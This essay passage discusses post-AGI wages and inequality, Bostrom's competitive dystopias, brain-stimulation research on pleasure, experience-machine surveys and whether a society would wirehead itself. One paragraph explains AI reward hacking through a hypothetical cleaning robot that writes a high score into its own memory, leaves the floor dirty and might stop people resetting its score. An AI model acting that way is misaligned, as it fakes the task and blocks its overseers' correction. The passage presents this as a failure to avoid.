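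AI that replaces only some of people's work can have the opposite effect. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace labour. More AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only if it is above a higher threshold, which is 3 when buildings, machines and other ordinary capital receive a third of income. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more while their share shrinks. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) suggests that the United States is in a similar position. Labour's share there fell from 67.8 per cent in 1987 to 58.4 per cent in 2019, and the paper estimates that further automation would still raise average wages. An AGI that could do everything a person does would have an elasticity far above both thresholds, so rising wages today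 don't show that wages would rise after AGI.

### Falling wages and rising incomes

A fall in wages need not make people poor. Suppose two people each earn $60,000 a year from work, and one of them also receives $10,000 from shares. AI then cuts wages by 90 per cent and multiplies the income from shares by ten. The shareholder's income rises from $70,000 to $106,000, while the other person's falls to $6,000.

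Hanson recommended in 1994 that people prepare for uploads by spreading their savings over many kinds of assets, and perhaps by selling part of their future wages to buy other investments. Those who did could stop working and still get richer. Many people have no savings, though. The notes on *Superintelligence* include a proposal for the government to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at age 18 and not let them sell it right away. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its earnings.

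Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect inequality to grow without strong redistribution. Until now, they argue, the rich could not pull ahead indefinitely because capital loses value and labor gains value when there are too few workers to use the capital. If AI supplied the labor, this limit would disappear, and people who saved more and earned better returns could keep increasing their share of wealth from one generation to the next.

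Caplan writes in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* that he and Hanson agreed on much of this after a long conversation. They expected wages to fall to subsistence for people and machines alike, because machines would be cheap and nearly perfect substitutes for people. Biological humans could still live far above subsistence, because they would also own land, capital and huge numbers of robots. Most minds, however, would be machines with nothing but their wages. Caplan's slogan for this was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after the economist Julian Simon, who argued that growing populations make people richer. He added that if robots have no mental states, they don't really consume their wages.

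The agreement assumes that competition affects the labour market but not who owns property. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi complains that people often leave key assumptions unstated when they debate AI and the economy, and secure property is easy to take for granted. Bostrom doubts that a less productive minority could protect its wealth for ever against much more powerful neighbours, who could seize it by force or get governments to pass laws in their favour.

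Hanson replies that large groups rarely rob smaller ones that are well integrated with them. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but they have tall friends and might worry about who would be next. He therefore advises against segregating uploads or treating them as slaves. When a reader of Overcoming Bias predicted a revolution if wages fell to subsistence, Hanson answered that storming the Bastille would only lower wages further, and the reader replied that the crowd might not know that. Hanson's comparison works best while the two groups need each other. Short people would lose friends, customers and colleagues, but machines that could do all the work might lose little by getting rid of idle owners.

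### Bostrom's two dystopias

In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, the Mindless Outsourcers, engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities and connect them to parts of other minds. An upload then rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts instead of using its own. Later it rents a language module to express its thoughts and an executive module to make its decisions. Some uploads prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and gradually lose out. Eventually there might be plenty of intelligent activity but no one to experience it. In his 2014 book Bostrom called this "a Disneyland with no children". He does not think replacing biological people with machines would in itself be a disaster, since a machine could be conscious too.

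In the second scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, minds are still conscious but have lost most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, dancing and friendship because these helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest minds might be those that worked without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. Slate Star Codex's *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014) goes further and argues that intense competition among minds able to edit themselves must remove everything that isn't as productive as possible, including love, family and art. Hanson's 1994 argument supports a weaker conclusion, because minds would keep any rest or friendship that made them more productive overall, such as the long walks on which a scientist has her best ideas.

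The first scenario requires consciousness to use resources that competing minds could save by doing without it, and nobody knows whether it does. If consciousness were a separate activity, like a commentary running alongside the real work, minds without it would need fewer resources. If it is part of how a brain plans and understands, removing it would also remove those abilities. Bostrom allows that the most efficient arrangement might be a mind roughly like a human one, because a mathematics module may work well only with the language module it developed alongside. He claims only that we have no good reason to be confident that a human-like mind is the most efficient. The best design for neurons in a skull may not be the best for software that can copy its parts and connect them at high speed.

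Play and art might also survive as displays of fitness. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to carry it, and wit or a fine singing voice may have served people in a similar way. Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads don't need mates to reproduce. Second, advanced minds may have easier ways to prove their qualities, such as letting an auditor inspect them. Third, the displays that survived might not be worth having, as when Kwakiutl chiefs competed at potlatch ceremonies by destroying their own wealth.

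In the discussion of *Superintelligence 17*, a reader asked why men don't already court women with a certificate from an accounting firm. Others answered that the first man to try it would look odd, and that a bank statement shows wealth but not social skill. An auditor who could read an upload's mind might certify social skill too. The objection is stronger against the idea that all art is display, since people also sing when they are alone.

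Bostrom distinguishes two ways in which minds that care about such things could be outcompeted. They could lose their resources to more efficient minds and die out, or they could survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the population and its wealth kept shrinking. For example, if they start with half of all wealth and increase it by 1 per cent a year while the others increase theirs by 2 per cent, after 300 years they will be twenty times as rich as they were but own only 5 per cent of the total.

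Strict property rights could prevent the first outcome but not the second. The comfortable humans in the agreement between Hanson and Caplan would still be outcompeted in the second sense. Bostrom doesn't think the less efficient kind of mind would be certain to die out if the two kinds went to war over resources. Unlike plants competing for light, its members could make alliances, and some might join the winning side early in return for permanent protection. They would have to choose the right side, and their allies would need a way to make unbreakable promises.

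## What wireheading is

Wireheads would have plenty of enjoyment without needing to do anything for it, unlike the minds in Bostrom's second dystopia, which would work all the time and enjoy nothing. The word "wirehead" comes from the science fiction writer Larry Niven, whose 1969 novella *Death by Ecstasy* features people who run a current into the pleasure centres of their brains. Scientists had already been doing something similar to rats for fifteen years.

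### Rats that stimulated their own brains

In the early 1950s the psychologist James Olds was testing an electrode in a rat's brain with brief bursts of current. He noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last burst, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999).

Olds and his colleague Peter Milner then let rats control the current themselves. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (1954) describes how they implanted electrodes at various points in the brains of 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever. The lever delivered current for some hours and did nothing for shorter periods. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954)*, four rats with electrodes in the septal area, deep in the forebrain, responded 75 to 92 per cent of the time when the lever worked, but only 6 to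 21 per cent when it didn't. Two others, with electrodes in a region that relays sound, responded only when the current was off, so they probably disliked it.

A half-minute counted towards these percentages if it contained at least one response, so a rat could have scored 100 per cent with as few as 120 presses an hour. The famous high rates come from later experiments, which Olds (1958) reviewed in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. When the pedal delivered no current, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and no more than about five times an hour after that. With a rewarding current, they pressed between 200 and 7,000 times an hour, depending on where the electrode was. One rat kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

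Rats would also cross an electrified grid to reach the lever, putting up with more painful shocks to their feet than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours would endure for food. Olds wondered whether the pressing was just a compulsion that developed in a small box, so he put the lever at the end of a maze. The rats evidently learned where the current was and went to get it. Their average time on the first run of the day, before they had received any current, fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to 12 seconds on the fourth.

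Some rats did get enough. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed the pedal 1,000 times an hour when it had access for only an hour a day, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. The popular image of a rat that can't stop pressing fits rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus much better.

### The human cases

Unlike rats, people can describe how brain stimulation feels. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Robert Heath of Tulane University began implanting electrodes in patients with epilepsy, schizophrenia and depression, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, an extract from a book by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks. He most often pressed the button connected to his septal area. It made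 him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm, but he never reached one and often felt impatient and anxious. The stimulation also greatly relieved his narcolepsy, which gave him another reason to press the button.

Heath's paper *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963) reports on two patients and concludes that people will stimulate parts of their brains at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. This is plausible, since people also scratch mosquito bites until they bleed.

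Heath's best-known patient is B-19, a suicidally depressed man of 24. Heath was also trying to change B-19's sexual orientation, which doctors now recognise as unethical. According to the BBC's *The science of addiction*, B-19 pressed his button over 1,000 times a session. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, say he reported pleasure and euphoria. Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective neuroscience of pleasure*, are sceptical, because Heath never quotes him as saying that it felt nice. The button aroused him sexually without bringing him to orgasm, and it made him want sex rather than serving as a substitute for it. Doctors often summarise what patients tell them, so the missing quotation is only weak evidence that B-19 felt no pleasure. But Heath's summary is not strong evidence that he did, because Heath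 had an interest in the treatment's success.

The clearest human case of compulsion came later. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode implanted in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to get a stronger current, according to a passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008). She sometimes begged for help limiting her access to the device, but always soon demanded it back. The current gave her erotic sensations mixed with anxiety and made her extremely thirsty. She clearly wanted the stimulation badly, but it is much less clear that she enjoyed it.

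### Wanting and liking

Neuroscientists now distinguish liking a reward, which is the pleasure it gives, from wanting it, which is the motivation to get it. The two usually occur together, but a person can want something without liking it much, as when a man checks his phone every few minutes although the messages rarely please him. Kent Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues thought the two always occurred together, and that experiments on rats changed their minds.

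Researchers measure how much a rat likes a taste by watching its face. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and newborn babies react similarly. *Pleasure systems in the brain* (Berridge and Kringelbach, 2015) describes an experiment with the kind of electrodes that rats will work to switch on. The current made the rats eat at least four times as much as usual, but it didn't make them lick their lips more when they tasted sugar, and if anything they gaped more.

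Drugs and brain damage can also separate the two. Rats that have lost about 99 per cent of the relevant dopamine neurons still lick their lips at sugar as much as before, and extra dopamine makes rats work harder for a reward without increasing their signs of pleasure. Opioid drugs injected into certain tiny "hotspots" do increase those signs, roughly doubling the lip-licking.

But lip-licking only shows how much a rat likes the sugar, and the current might still give it some other pleasure. So Berridge and Kringelbach looked at what people with electrodes report. Depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the brain's reward system, usually couldn't tell whether the current was on. When doctors switched it on, one man said he planned to visit Cologne Cathedral, and he went the next day. A woman said she would like to take up bowling again. The current seems to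 have made these activities more attractive without feeling good itself.

These patients' depression might have dulled their pleasure, and their electrodes may not have had the same effects as Heath's. Berridge and Kringelbach allow that some electrodes may produce real pleasure. Olds, who had written of "pleasure centers" in 1956, called the question unanswered in his last publication, in 1977. In any case, the number of presses measures how much a person or a rat wants the current, not how pleasant it is, so 7,000 presses an hour needn't feel better than 200.

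### The definition and its hard cases

All pleasure involves the brain, but wireheading produces pleasure by acting on the brain or mind "directly". A joke amuses you because you hear and understand it, whereas a wire in the right place could make you feel amused without one. By this definition, the rats that inspired the idea may not have been wireheads, because they may have felt little pleasure.

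The table applies the definition to six cases. It assumes that the electrode really does give pleasure.

| Case | Does pleasure still depend on what happens? | Does the person still act? | Do beliefs stay true? | Is it reversible? | Is it wireheading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrode | Only on the current | Perhaps only to press the button | Yes | Yes, if someone switches it off | Yes |
| Heroin | Much less during a high | Yes, but more and more to get heroin | Mostly | Often, with difficulty | Yes |
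| Antidepressant | Yes, often more than before | Yes, often more than before | Yes | Usually | No |
| Perfect simulated life | On simulated events, or only on a script | Inside the simulation, if at all | Not if the user takes it for real | If the user can leave | Sometimes |
| Raised baseline mood | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if it is genetic | No |
| Absorbing game | Yes, on the game | Yes, mostly in the game | Yes | Yes, by stopping | No |

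Heroin fits the definition because it gives pleasure chemically, regardless of what else happens in the user's life. But users don't necessarily become passive. According to HedWeb's *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering*, rats and monkeys with unlimited heroin still eat and sleep, while those with unlimited cocaine do almost nothing except take it, and die within a month. The two drugs don't divide neatly into one that acts on liking and one that acts on wanting. *Heroin and its metabolites* reports that heroin also makes it easier to get rats to stimulate their own brains, and many people who take cocaine find it very pleasant. Berridge and Kringelbach suggest that cocaine may indirectly release the brain's own opioids, or that people may partly mistake intense wanting for pleasure.

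An antidepressant also acts directly on the brain, but when it works, it lets the patient enjoy things again. If she enjoys dinner with her sister for the first time in a year, the pleasure comes from the dinner and would stop if they quarreled. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* discusses treating severe depression by running current through the medial forebrain bundle, a nerve tract where rats press a lever especially vigorously to get stimulation. An electrode there could therefore be a treatment or a wirehead's device, depending on whether it restored the patient's interest in other things or replaced it.

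A perfect simulated life is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a woman spends her days in a virtual world where she climbs mountains with friends who are also logged in. If she can fail to reach the top and is pleased when she succeeds, her pleasure comes from an activity, and only the mountain is artificial. Now suppose the machine feeds her a script in which she always succeeds, as in the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, and makes her forget that it is a script. That is wireheading, because she feels the satisfaction of an achievement without having achieved anything. In Caplan's simulation, a god-like person can make anything happen by thinking it. His case falls in between, because he knows what he is doing and makes choices but can't fail.

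An absorbing game is easier to classify. It isn't wireheading, because it affects the player through what he sees and does. This is true even if he plays for sixteen hours a day and neglects his children as badly as any addict, and even if the designers carefully timed the rewards to keep him playing. A society of such players might look much like a society of wireheads from the outside, but game designers have to keep finding things that people enjoy doing, whereas someone with a good enough electrode wouldn't need anything else to enjoy.

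Whether wireheading can be reversed also depends on the user, not only on the technology. Portenoy and colleagues describe a woman whose device anyone could have switched off. She sometimes wanted help limiting her use of it, but she couldn't stick to that decision.

### Pearce's higher baseline

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering without turning people into wireheads. He proposes using biotechnology to raise the hedonic set-point, the level of mood people tend to return to after good or bad events. Their mood would still go up and down, but within a much happier range. EA Forum's *David Pearce* quotes his phrase for this, "information-sensitive gradients of intelligent bliss".

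Suppose a woman's mood usually varies between −5 and 5, and a genetic change raises the whole range by 12, to between 7 and 17. If she loses her job, her mood might fall from 13 to 8. She still feels better than she ever did before the change, but worse than she did yesterday, so her mood gives her a reason to look for work. It would give her none if it stayed at 17 whatever happened. Pearce (2019), in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, adds that people expect to remain themselves after a change of set-point, with most of their values, memories and preferences, but not after being turned into "utilitronium", matter rearranged to produce as much pleasure as possible.

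Pearce's proposal falls outside the definition of wireheading only if the gradients of pleasure still guide what people do. Nobody has shown that a drop from 13 to 8 would motivate people as strongly as real distress does. People born without the ability to feel pain often injure themselves badly because they don't notice burns and broken bones. A drop in pleasure would have to give the same warning as pain, strongly enough to make someone pull her hand off the stove. If the range were only 16.9 to 17, she might no longer care much what happened, and she would be close to wireheading.

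*Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026) revises an essay Pearce first published in 1999. In the original, he said that stimulating the brain's pleasure centres never becomes less enjoyable, and he treated the rats as blissful. He now accepts the distinction between wanting and liking, and describes the lever-pressing rat as "in a sense, urgently miserable". That may go too far in the other direction, since wanting can feel like happy anticipation as well as frustration. But the distinction helps his case, because if liking and wanting have different mechanisms, it may be possible to increase pleasure without causing a compulsion.

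He also points to patients whose severe depression lifts when doctors stimulate a part of the brain called area 25. They become more interested in work, friends and art, and don't press buttons compulsively. But these patients went from misery to a roughly ordinary mood, so we can't infer what would happen to people who went from ordinary mood to permanent bliss. No one yet knows how to make the genetic change, either. Pearce notes that researchers have linked hundreds of genetic variants to well-being, and that thousands may influence it, each with a small effect. He doesn't expect anyone to edit them in embryos soon.

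### The other meaning of the word

AI researchers use "wireheading" for a different problem, in which an AI system tampers with its own reward signal. In reinforcement learning, a system gets a numerical reward for good results, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. A cleaning robot that got points for a spotless floor might find a way to write a huge score into its own memory and leave the floor dirty. This is an extreme form of reward hacking, which also includes exploiting a bug in a game to score points. Like a person with an electrode in their brain, the robot gets the reward without doing what was supposed to earn it. But the robot needn't feel any pleasure, and it might stay busy, for example by stopping people from resetting its score. Its makers would have failed to get it to do what they wanted, which can happen even if no people wirehead. The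 social scenario is about what people, or other minds that can feel pleasure, spend their lives on.

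## Whether a whole society would wirehead itself

Wireheading would make little difference to the long-run future if only a few thousand people did it. For most of a society to wirehead permanently, the technology would have to become cheap and safe, most people would have to choose it, few could later go back, and the society would have to keep running without much effort from its members. These conditions affect one another, so we can't estimate the overall probability by multiplying four separate ones. For example, if machines did all the work, people would also have fewer duties to keep them from wireheading.

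The easiest assumption to accept is that a society could develop the technology to wirehead itself, given enough time. Today an electrode requires expensive brain surgery that sometimes causes bleeding or infection, and nobody knows where to put it to produce lasting pleasure rather than craving. But no known law of nature rules out a better device, and someone would only have to invent it once. A civilisation whose technology stalled near the present level might never invent one.

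### Nozick's machine

Philosophers have studied the premise about choice more than the others, though for a different purpose. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experience you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes on your brain. You would choose the experiences in advance and, once inside, believe they were real. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that we care about more than how our lives feel from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes his request to ignore "who will service the machines if everyone plugs in". He could reasonably set that question aside in an argument about what makes a life good, but anyone forecasting whether a whole society would plug in has to consider it.

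In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's original case to 79 first-year students, and 66 of them (84 per cent) chose reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused had rejected something the story asks readers to assume, such as by worrying that the machine might break down. If that third had accepted, the share plugging in would have risen from 16 to about 45 per cent. People offered a real device could sensibly worry about breakdowns, but the worry would probably fade once their neighbours had used theirs safely for thirty years.

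In a study published in 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that their whole life so far had taken place inside the machine, and that they could now unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent wanted to return to reality when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, and 50 per cent when told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. De Brigard argues that people value the life they already have, even if it is virtual.

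Only 24 students answered each version, so the true figure could easily be between 30 and 70 per cent rather than 50. In another version, De Brigard stressed that real life would be nothing like the life they knew, and 59 per cent chose to stay in the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith put a similar question to a more varied group in two countries, and 71 per cent chose to stay.

### Attachment to the life one has

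Status quo bias is an unreasonable preference for leaving things as they are. If it explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality for its own sake. But Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that De Brigard made the machine the status quo, so the bias remained but now favoured staying in the machine.

Weijers tried to balance the two sides with a story about a stranger called Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one permanently. Of 77 students, about 55 per cent thought the machine would be best for him.

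Rowland then told 81 online workers almost the same story but made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of them chose reality for Boris. They could not answer that it made no difference, though only one of the 73 gave an explanation like that. The two results are compatible if many people value both reality and pleasure but would give up reality for enough pleasure. A wirehead's device would offer a great deal of pleasure, so Weijers's version is the better guide to how many people would want one.

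Status quo bias seems to explain less than half of the difference between 16 and 55 per cent. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, attributes about 12 points of it to balancing the status quo, 16 to removing distractions from the story, and 12 to asking about a stranger instead of oneself.

Some of what looks like bias may be reasonable. Smith argued that people who stay where they are want to keep things of real value, such as their friends and their home. Weijers tested this with two surveys of American online workers. In the first, 42 per cent of 140 people said that accepting a permanent place in a far more enjoyable machine would be best for them. In the second, the scenario was that their family and friends had all already moved into machines of their own, and 68 per cent of 101 people said they should accept. Weijers concluded in a later talk, *There's No Place Like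 Home* (2019), that people don't want to lose the experience of their existing relationships, whether or not this is a bias.

For a forecast, it matters little whether the attachment is reasonable, because people would act on it either way. It would slow the spread of the machines at first, since early users would have to leave everyone behind, and speed it up later, as more of people's friends were inside. Suppose the share of people who accept rises in a straight line from 42 per cent, when none of their friends are inside, to 68 per cent, when all of them are. If a share p of everyone is already inside, the share who want to be inside is 0.42 + 0.26p. This equals p when p is about 0.57, so uptake would level off at about 57 per cent, well short of the whole society.

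These figures are rough, because respondents were told to ignore the effect on their families and to say what would be best for them rather than what they would do. In the first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed that week were more likely to accept, but Weijers tested many possible predictors without correcting for this, so some of these links may be due to chance. The machine in the surveys also deceives its users, which an electrode would not do. When Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that gave pleasure without changing how people perceived the world, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The pill is closer to wireheading, so surveys about the machine may understate the appeal of wireheading.

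De Brigard's results also bear on whether people would leave the machine. Half of his students would have stayed in even with a fortune outside. But a small majority of those who knew nothing about their real lives wanted to leave, so habit alone wouldn't keep everyone in. A real device might keep more people in, because it could change what they wanted. Users of Nozick's machine don't know there is anything to leave. *Reality Doesn't Matter* (De Brigard, 2025) compares the machine with the online world Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences. Second Life users, however, can log out whenever they like.

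### One small step at a time

The surveys cover a single, enormous choice, but people might come to wirehead themselves through many small ones. People already adjust their moods on purpose. *Our Motives*, a collection of Hanson's blog posts, quotes research in which listeners' most important personal use of music was to regulate their feelings.

A superstimulus is an exaggerated version of something that animals evolved to respond to. Niko Tinbergen found that oystercatchers preferred a giant artificial egg to their own, even though they could hardly sit on it. Sweets, pornography and slot machines may affect people in a similar way. Hanson blames a similar mismatch between evolved responses and modern life for the low birth rates of rich people. Companies sell whatever brings customers back, so each new product needs to be only a little more absorbing than the last. People who are used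 to such products might find a device that acts directly on the brain less strange.

In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala argues that people have stayed recognisably human partly because they could not edit their own desires. Once they can, someone having a bad day might adjust herself to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss would then seem less unappealing, and she might make another small change. Sotala asks how anyone with that option always available could avoid envying people who are never unhappy.

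This argument is plausible for any single step, but the whole series requires a very high chance of continuing at each one. If there were 100 steps and each had a 99 per cent chance of leading to the next, 37 per cent of people would take them all. At 95 per cent per step, fewer than 1 per cent would. The temptation therefore has to stay very strong or grow along the way. It might grow, because the earlier changes would have altered the person making each later decision. But it might also weaken, since a woman who has made herself content has less reason to envy anyone. She might stop at a cheerful, busy life of the kind Pearce hopes for. She would be more likely to continue if a change increased her wanting along with her pleasure.

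### Chatbots as company

The best recent evidence on artificial substitutes for a basic human pleasure is about friendship. According to Infobae's *Un tercio de los jóvenes de 15 a 22 años usa chatbots* (2026), Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital interviewed 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries between May and August 2026. A third had used AI for company, 68 per cent for advice and 82 per cent to look for information. Half of the daily users had used it for company.

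Few of them seem to have replaced their friends. In the median country, 93 per cent had a close friend whom they saw in person, though only 41 per cent rated that friendship as high quality. These figures may not represent all young people in the 16 countries, because the participants in 14 of them were not a random sample. In an earlier survey of 1,060 American teenagers, reported in CDR.cz's *„Nikdy mě neodsoudí.“ AI společníci si získávají důvěru osamělých dětí*, 67 per cent found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people, and 10 per cent found it more satisfying.

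Khaberni's *دراسة* reports that young people in the Gallup study who used AI for company had 70 per cent higher odds of being very lonely than those who did not, after the researchers allowed for other factors. If 20 per cent of those who did not were very lonely, for example, about 30 per cent of those who did would be.

This doesn't show that chatbots make people lonely. Lonely people may turn to chatbots because they have nobody else to talk to, or something else could cause both. For example, a boy whose family moves to a new town might lose his friends and have long evenings to fill, so he feels lonely and talks to a chatbot, but he would have been just as lonely without it. Researchers can allow only for the factors they measured. The Gallup researchers say that their data can't settle the question.

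An experiment can test whether chatbots reduce loneliness, because the researchers decide who talks to one. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tools could fight the loneliness endemic* describes two such experiments by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In one, with about 1,100 people, those who used an AI companion for a week reported an average drop in loneliness of 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the other, with 600 people, fifteen minutes with an AI companion reduced loneliness by 20 points and fifteen minutes with a person reduced it by 19, while watching YouTube had no such effect.

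The experiments lasted a week at most, so they don't show what happens over years. An AI companion might relieve the loneliness that would otherwise push someone to go out and meet people, or it might give a shy person practice at talking to them. Talking to a chatbot also isn't wireheading, since the pleasure comes from the conversation. The evidence shows that many people will accept an artificial source of comfort and that it can work for a while, but not that they would give up everything else for it.

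### Why abstainers might inherit the world

Sotala also compares humanity with viral RNA that the biologist Sol Spiegelman kept in a laboratory in 1967. The dish contained everything the RNA needed to copy itself, and Spiegelman repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. After 74 generations the strands had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter strands copied faster. Sotala uses the experiment to show what can happen when a constraint disappears. But selection in the dish favoured whatever reproduced fastest, and a wirehead may not reproduce at all.

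The main objection to the wireheading scenario is that people who abstain will have more children and will also run the farms, the power stations and the army. A commenter on *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* argued that if entertainment competes with having children, people will evolve to be "less entertainable". The same should apply to a device that gives pleasure directly.

Suppose 99 per cent of the world's people wirehead themselves and have no children, while the remaining 80 million grow by 1 per cent a year. The wireheads die of old age within about a century, and the abstainers' descendants number eight billion after about 460 years, which is a brief interruption on the timescale of this debate.

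It assumes, however, that the abstainers' children abstain too. In Weijers's second survey, 32 per cent would have stayed out even after their family and friends had gone in. If the same share of each new generation stayed out, abstaining women would need more than three daughters each to keep their numbers steady. With exactly three, about as many as Amish women have, their numbers would fall by 4 per cent per generation.

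But children tend to resemble their parents. If the daughters of abstainers were even slightly more resistant than average, 34 per cent of them might stay out instead of 32, and the group would grow. Each generation would be the children of people who had refused, so resistance should build up through both genes and upbringing. But the device could improve too, and engineers may improve it faster than selection builds resistance. Another participant in that discussion suggested that social controls might hold back runaway breeding, much as a body's immune system destroys most of the cells that begin to multiply out of control.

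Selection would also have little effect on people who plugged in after raising a family. If everyone had children at 25, entered a machine at 45 and died at 100, then 55 per cent of a stable population would be inside at any time, yet people would be no less likely to have children than before. Those under 45 would have some reason to maintain the machines, because they would one day want a place in them.

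### When the objection fails

The objection also fails if nobody abstains, but uptake would have to be almost perfectly universal. If one person in a million refused, the 8,000 abstainers would become eight billion after about 1,400 years of 1 per cent annual growth. If everyone wireheaded themselves and had no children, nobody would be left to outcompete them, but the society would die out within a lifetime unless its members stopped ageing.

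A lasting society of wireheads needs automated upkeep. If every hundred wireheads needed one human attendant, about 1 per cent of people would have to remain unwired, and these attendants would have complete power over the rest. Machines would have to grow the food, repair the equipment and, if the wireheads aged, produce and raise the next generation. A society that automated reproduction could grow as fast as neighbouring societies that did not wirehead. Selection would then favour the machines that were best at expanding, so the wireheads' laziness would no longer be a handicap.

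One participant in the discussion of Malthusian escapes mentioned Carl Shulman's suggestion that specialised AI systems without feelings might do most work most efficiently. In that case, minds that can feel pleasure wouldn't have to be productive, but the machines would need a dependable goal of looking after those minds. Machines that stopped doing this would have more resources for expansion, so selection might eliminate the wireheads by replacing the machines that cared for them with ones that didn't.

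Wireheads could also survive beside abstainers if something protected them, such as a strong defensive advantage, a singleton, or laws that the abstainers respected. A body at rest uses only about as much energy as an old-fashioned light bulb, so rich neighbours would lose little by leaving the wireheads alone. The loss would matter much more to neighbours living at subsistence, because the same energy could feed their own children.

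Protection wouldn't keep the wireheads a majority. Suppose there are eight billion of them, who never age and never multiply, alongside 80 million abstainers growing by 1 per cent a year. The wireheads would still be about 89 per cent of the total after 250 years, but 41 per cent after 500 and less than half a per cent after a thousand, even if none of them had died or lost any pleasure. The limits on growth would eventually stop the abstainers from multiplying too, but by then the wireheads could be a tiny minority.

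Wireheads might also remain a large minority for as long as abstainers kept joining them. Suppose 1 per cent of abstainers plug in each year, the number of remaining abstainers still grows by 0.5 per cent a year, and a wirehead lives for another 60 years on average. Wireheads would then settle at just under a third of the population, even if they never had children. Addiction to opium and alcohol has persisted for thousands of years in much the same way, with most addicts born to parents who weren't addicted. Selection would lower the share of wireheads only if it made later generations more resistant to wireheading.

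If only a minority wireheaded, other people would still argue, invent and change their laws. They could improve the devices, ban them or unplug someone who had asked to be woken after ten years. Nobody could correct a mistake if everyone wireheaded. A fault that slowly turned the pleasure into craving might go unnoticed forever, because the machines would detect people pressing their buttons as eagerly as before.

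## Which scenarios exclude one another and which combine

Wireheads who lived alongside abstainers would need protection. So would anyone else who spends time and money on things that don't help them compete, such as a village that closes its workshops all summer while the next village keeps working. Bostrom argues that in the long run only a singleton could protect such people. If he is right, the likelihood of the other scenarios depends heavily on whether a singleton forms.

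### Bostrom's case for global control

If competition leads by default to one of Bostrom's two dystopias, in which minds have lost either consciousness or most of what makes it worth having, people could try to stop such minds from appearing. Error correction could prevent simple copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, add new abilities or connect their modules to somebody else's, and nobody could predict all the results. To rule out every harmful variant, a society might have to ban experiments, self-improvement and social reform. Bostrom calls such a world "fossilized" and thinks it undesirable in itself. The ban would also come too late, because some people alive today would gladly give up all leisure to make more copies of themselves, and he sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical.

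Bostrom therefore prefers to change which kinds of mind prosper under competition. A government could tax the most efficient kinds and subsidise minds that still enjoy music and friendship. Suppose the two groups start out equally rich, and the efficient group's wealth grows by 6 per cent a year while the other's grows by 4 per cent. If the government moved a sixth of the efficient group's gains to the other group, the wealth of both would grow by 5 per cent. Outlawing the efficient minds would deprive everyone else of the work they do. Bostrom doesn't want to tax them out of existence, because robots that feel nothing could make everyone else richer, as long as the robots didn't crowd out the other minds.

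Bostrom gives several reasons why people who value music might need a government's help, even though they could pay for music themselves. One is that more powerful minds might rob them. Another is that some music lovers, or their descendants, would lose interest in music and start competing in earnest, and the group would shrink unless as many people joined as left. There is also a free-rider problem, because a million people might all want conscious, playful minds to exist in the far future, but each knows that one contribution would make no noticeable difference and so spends the money on something else.

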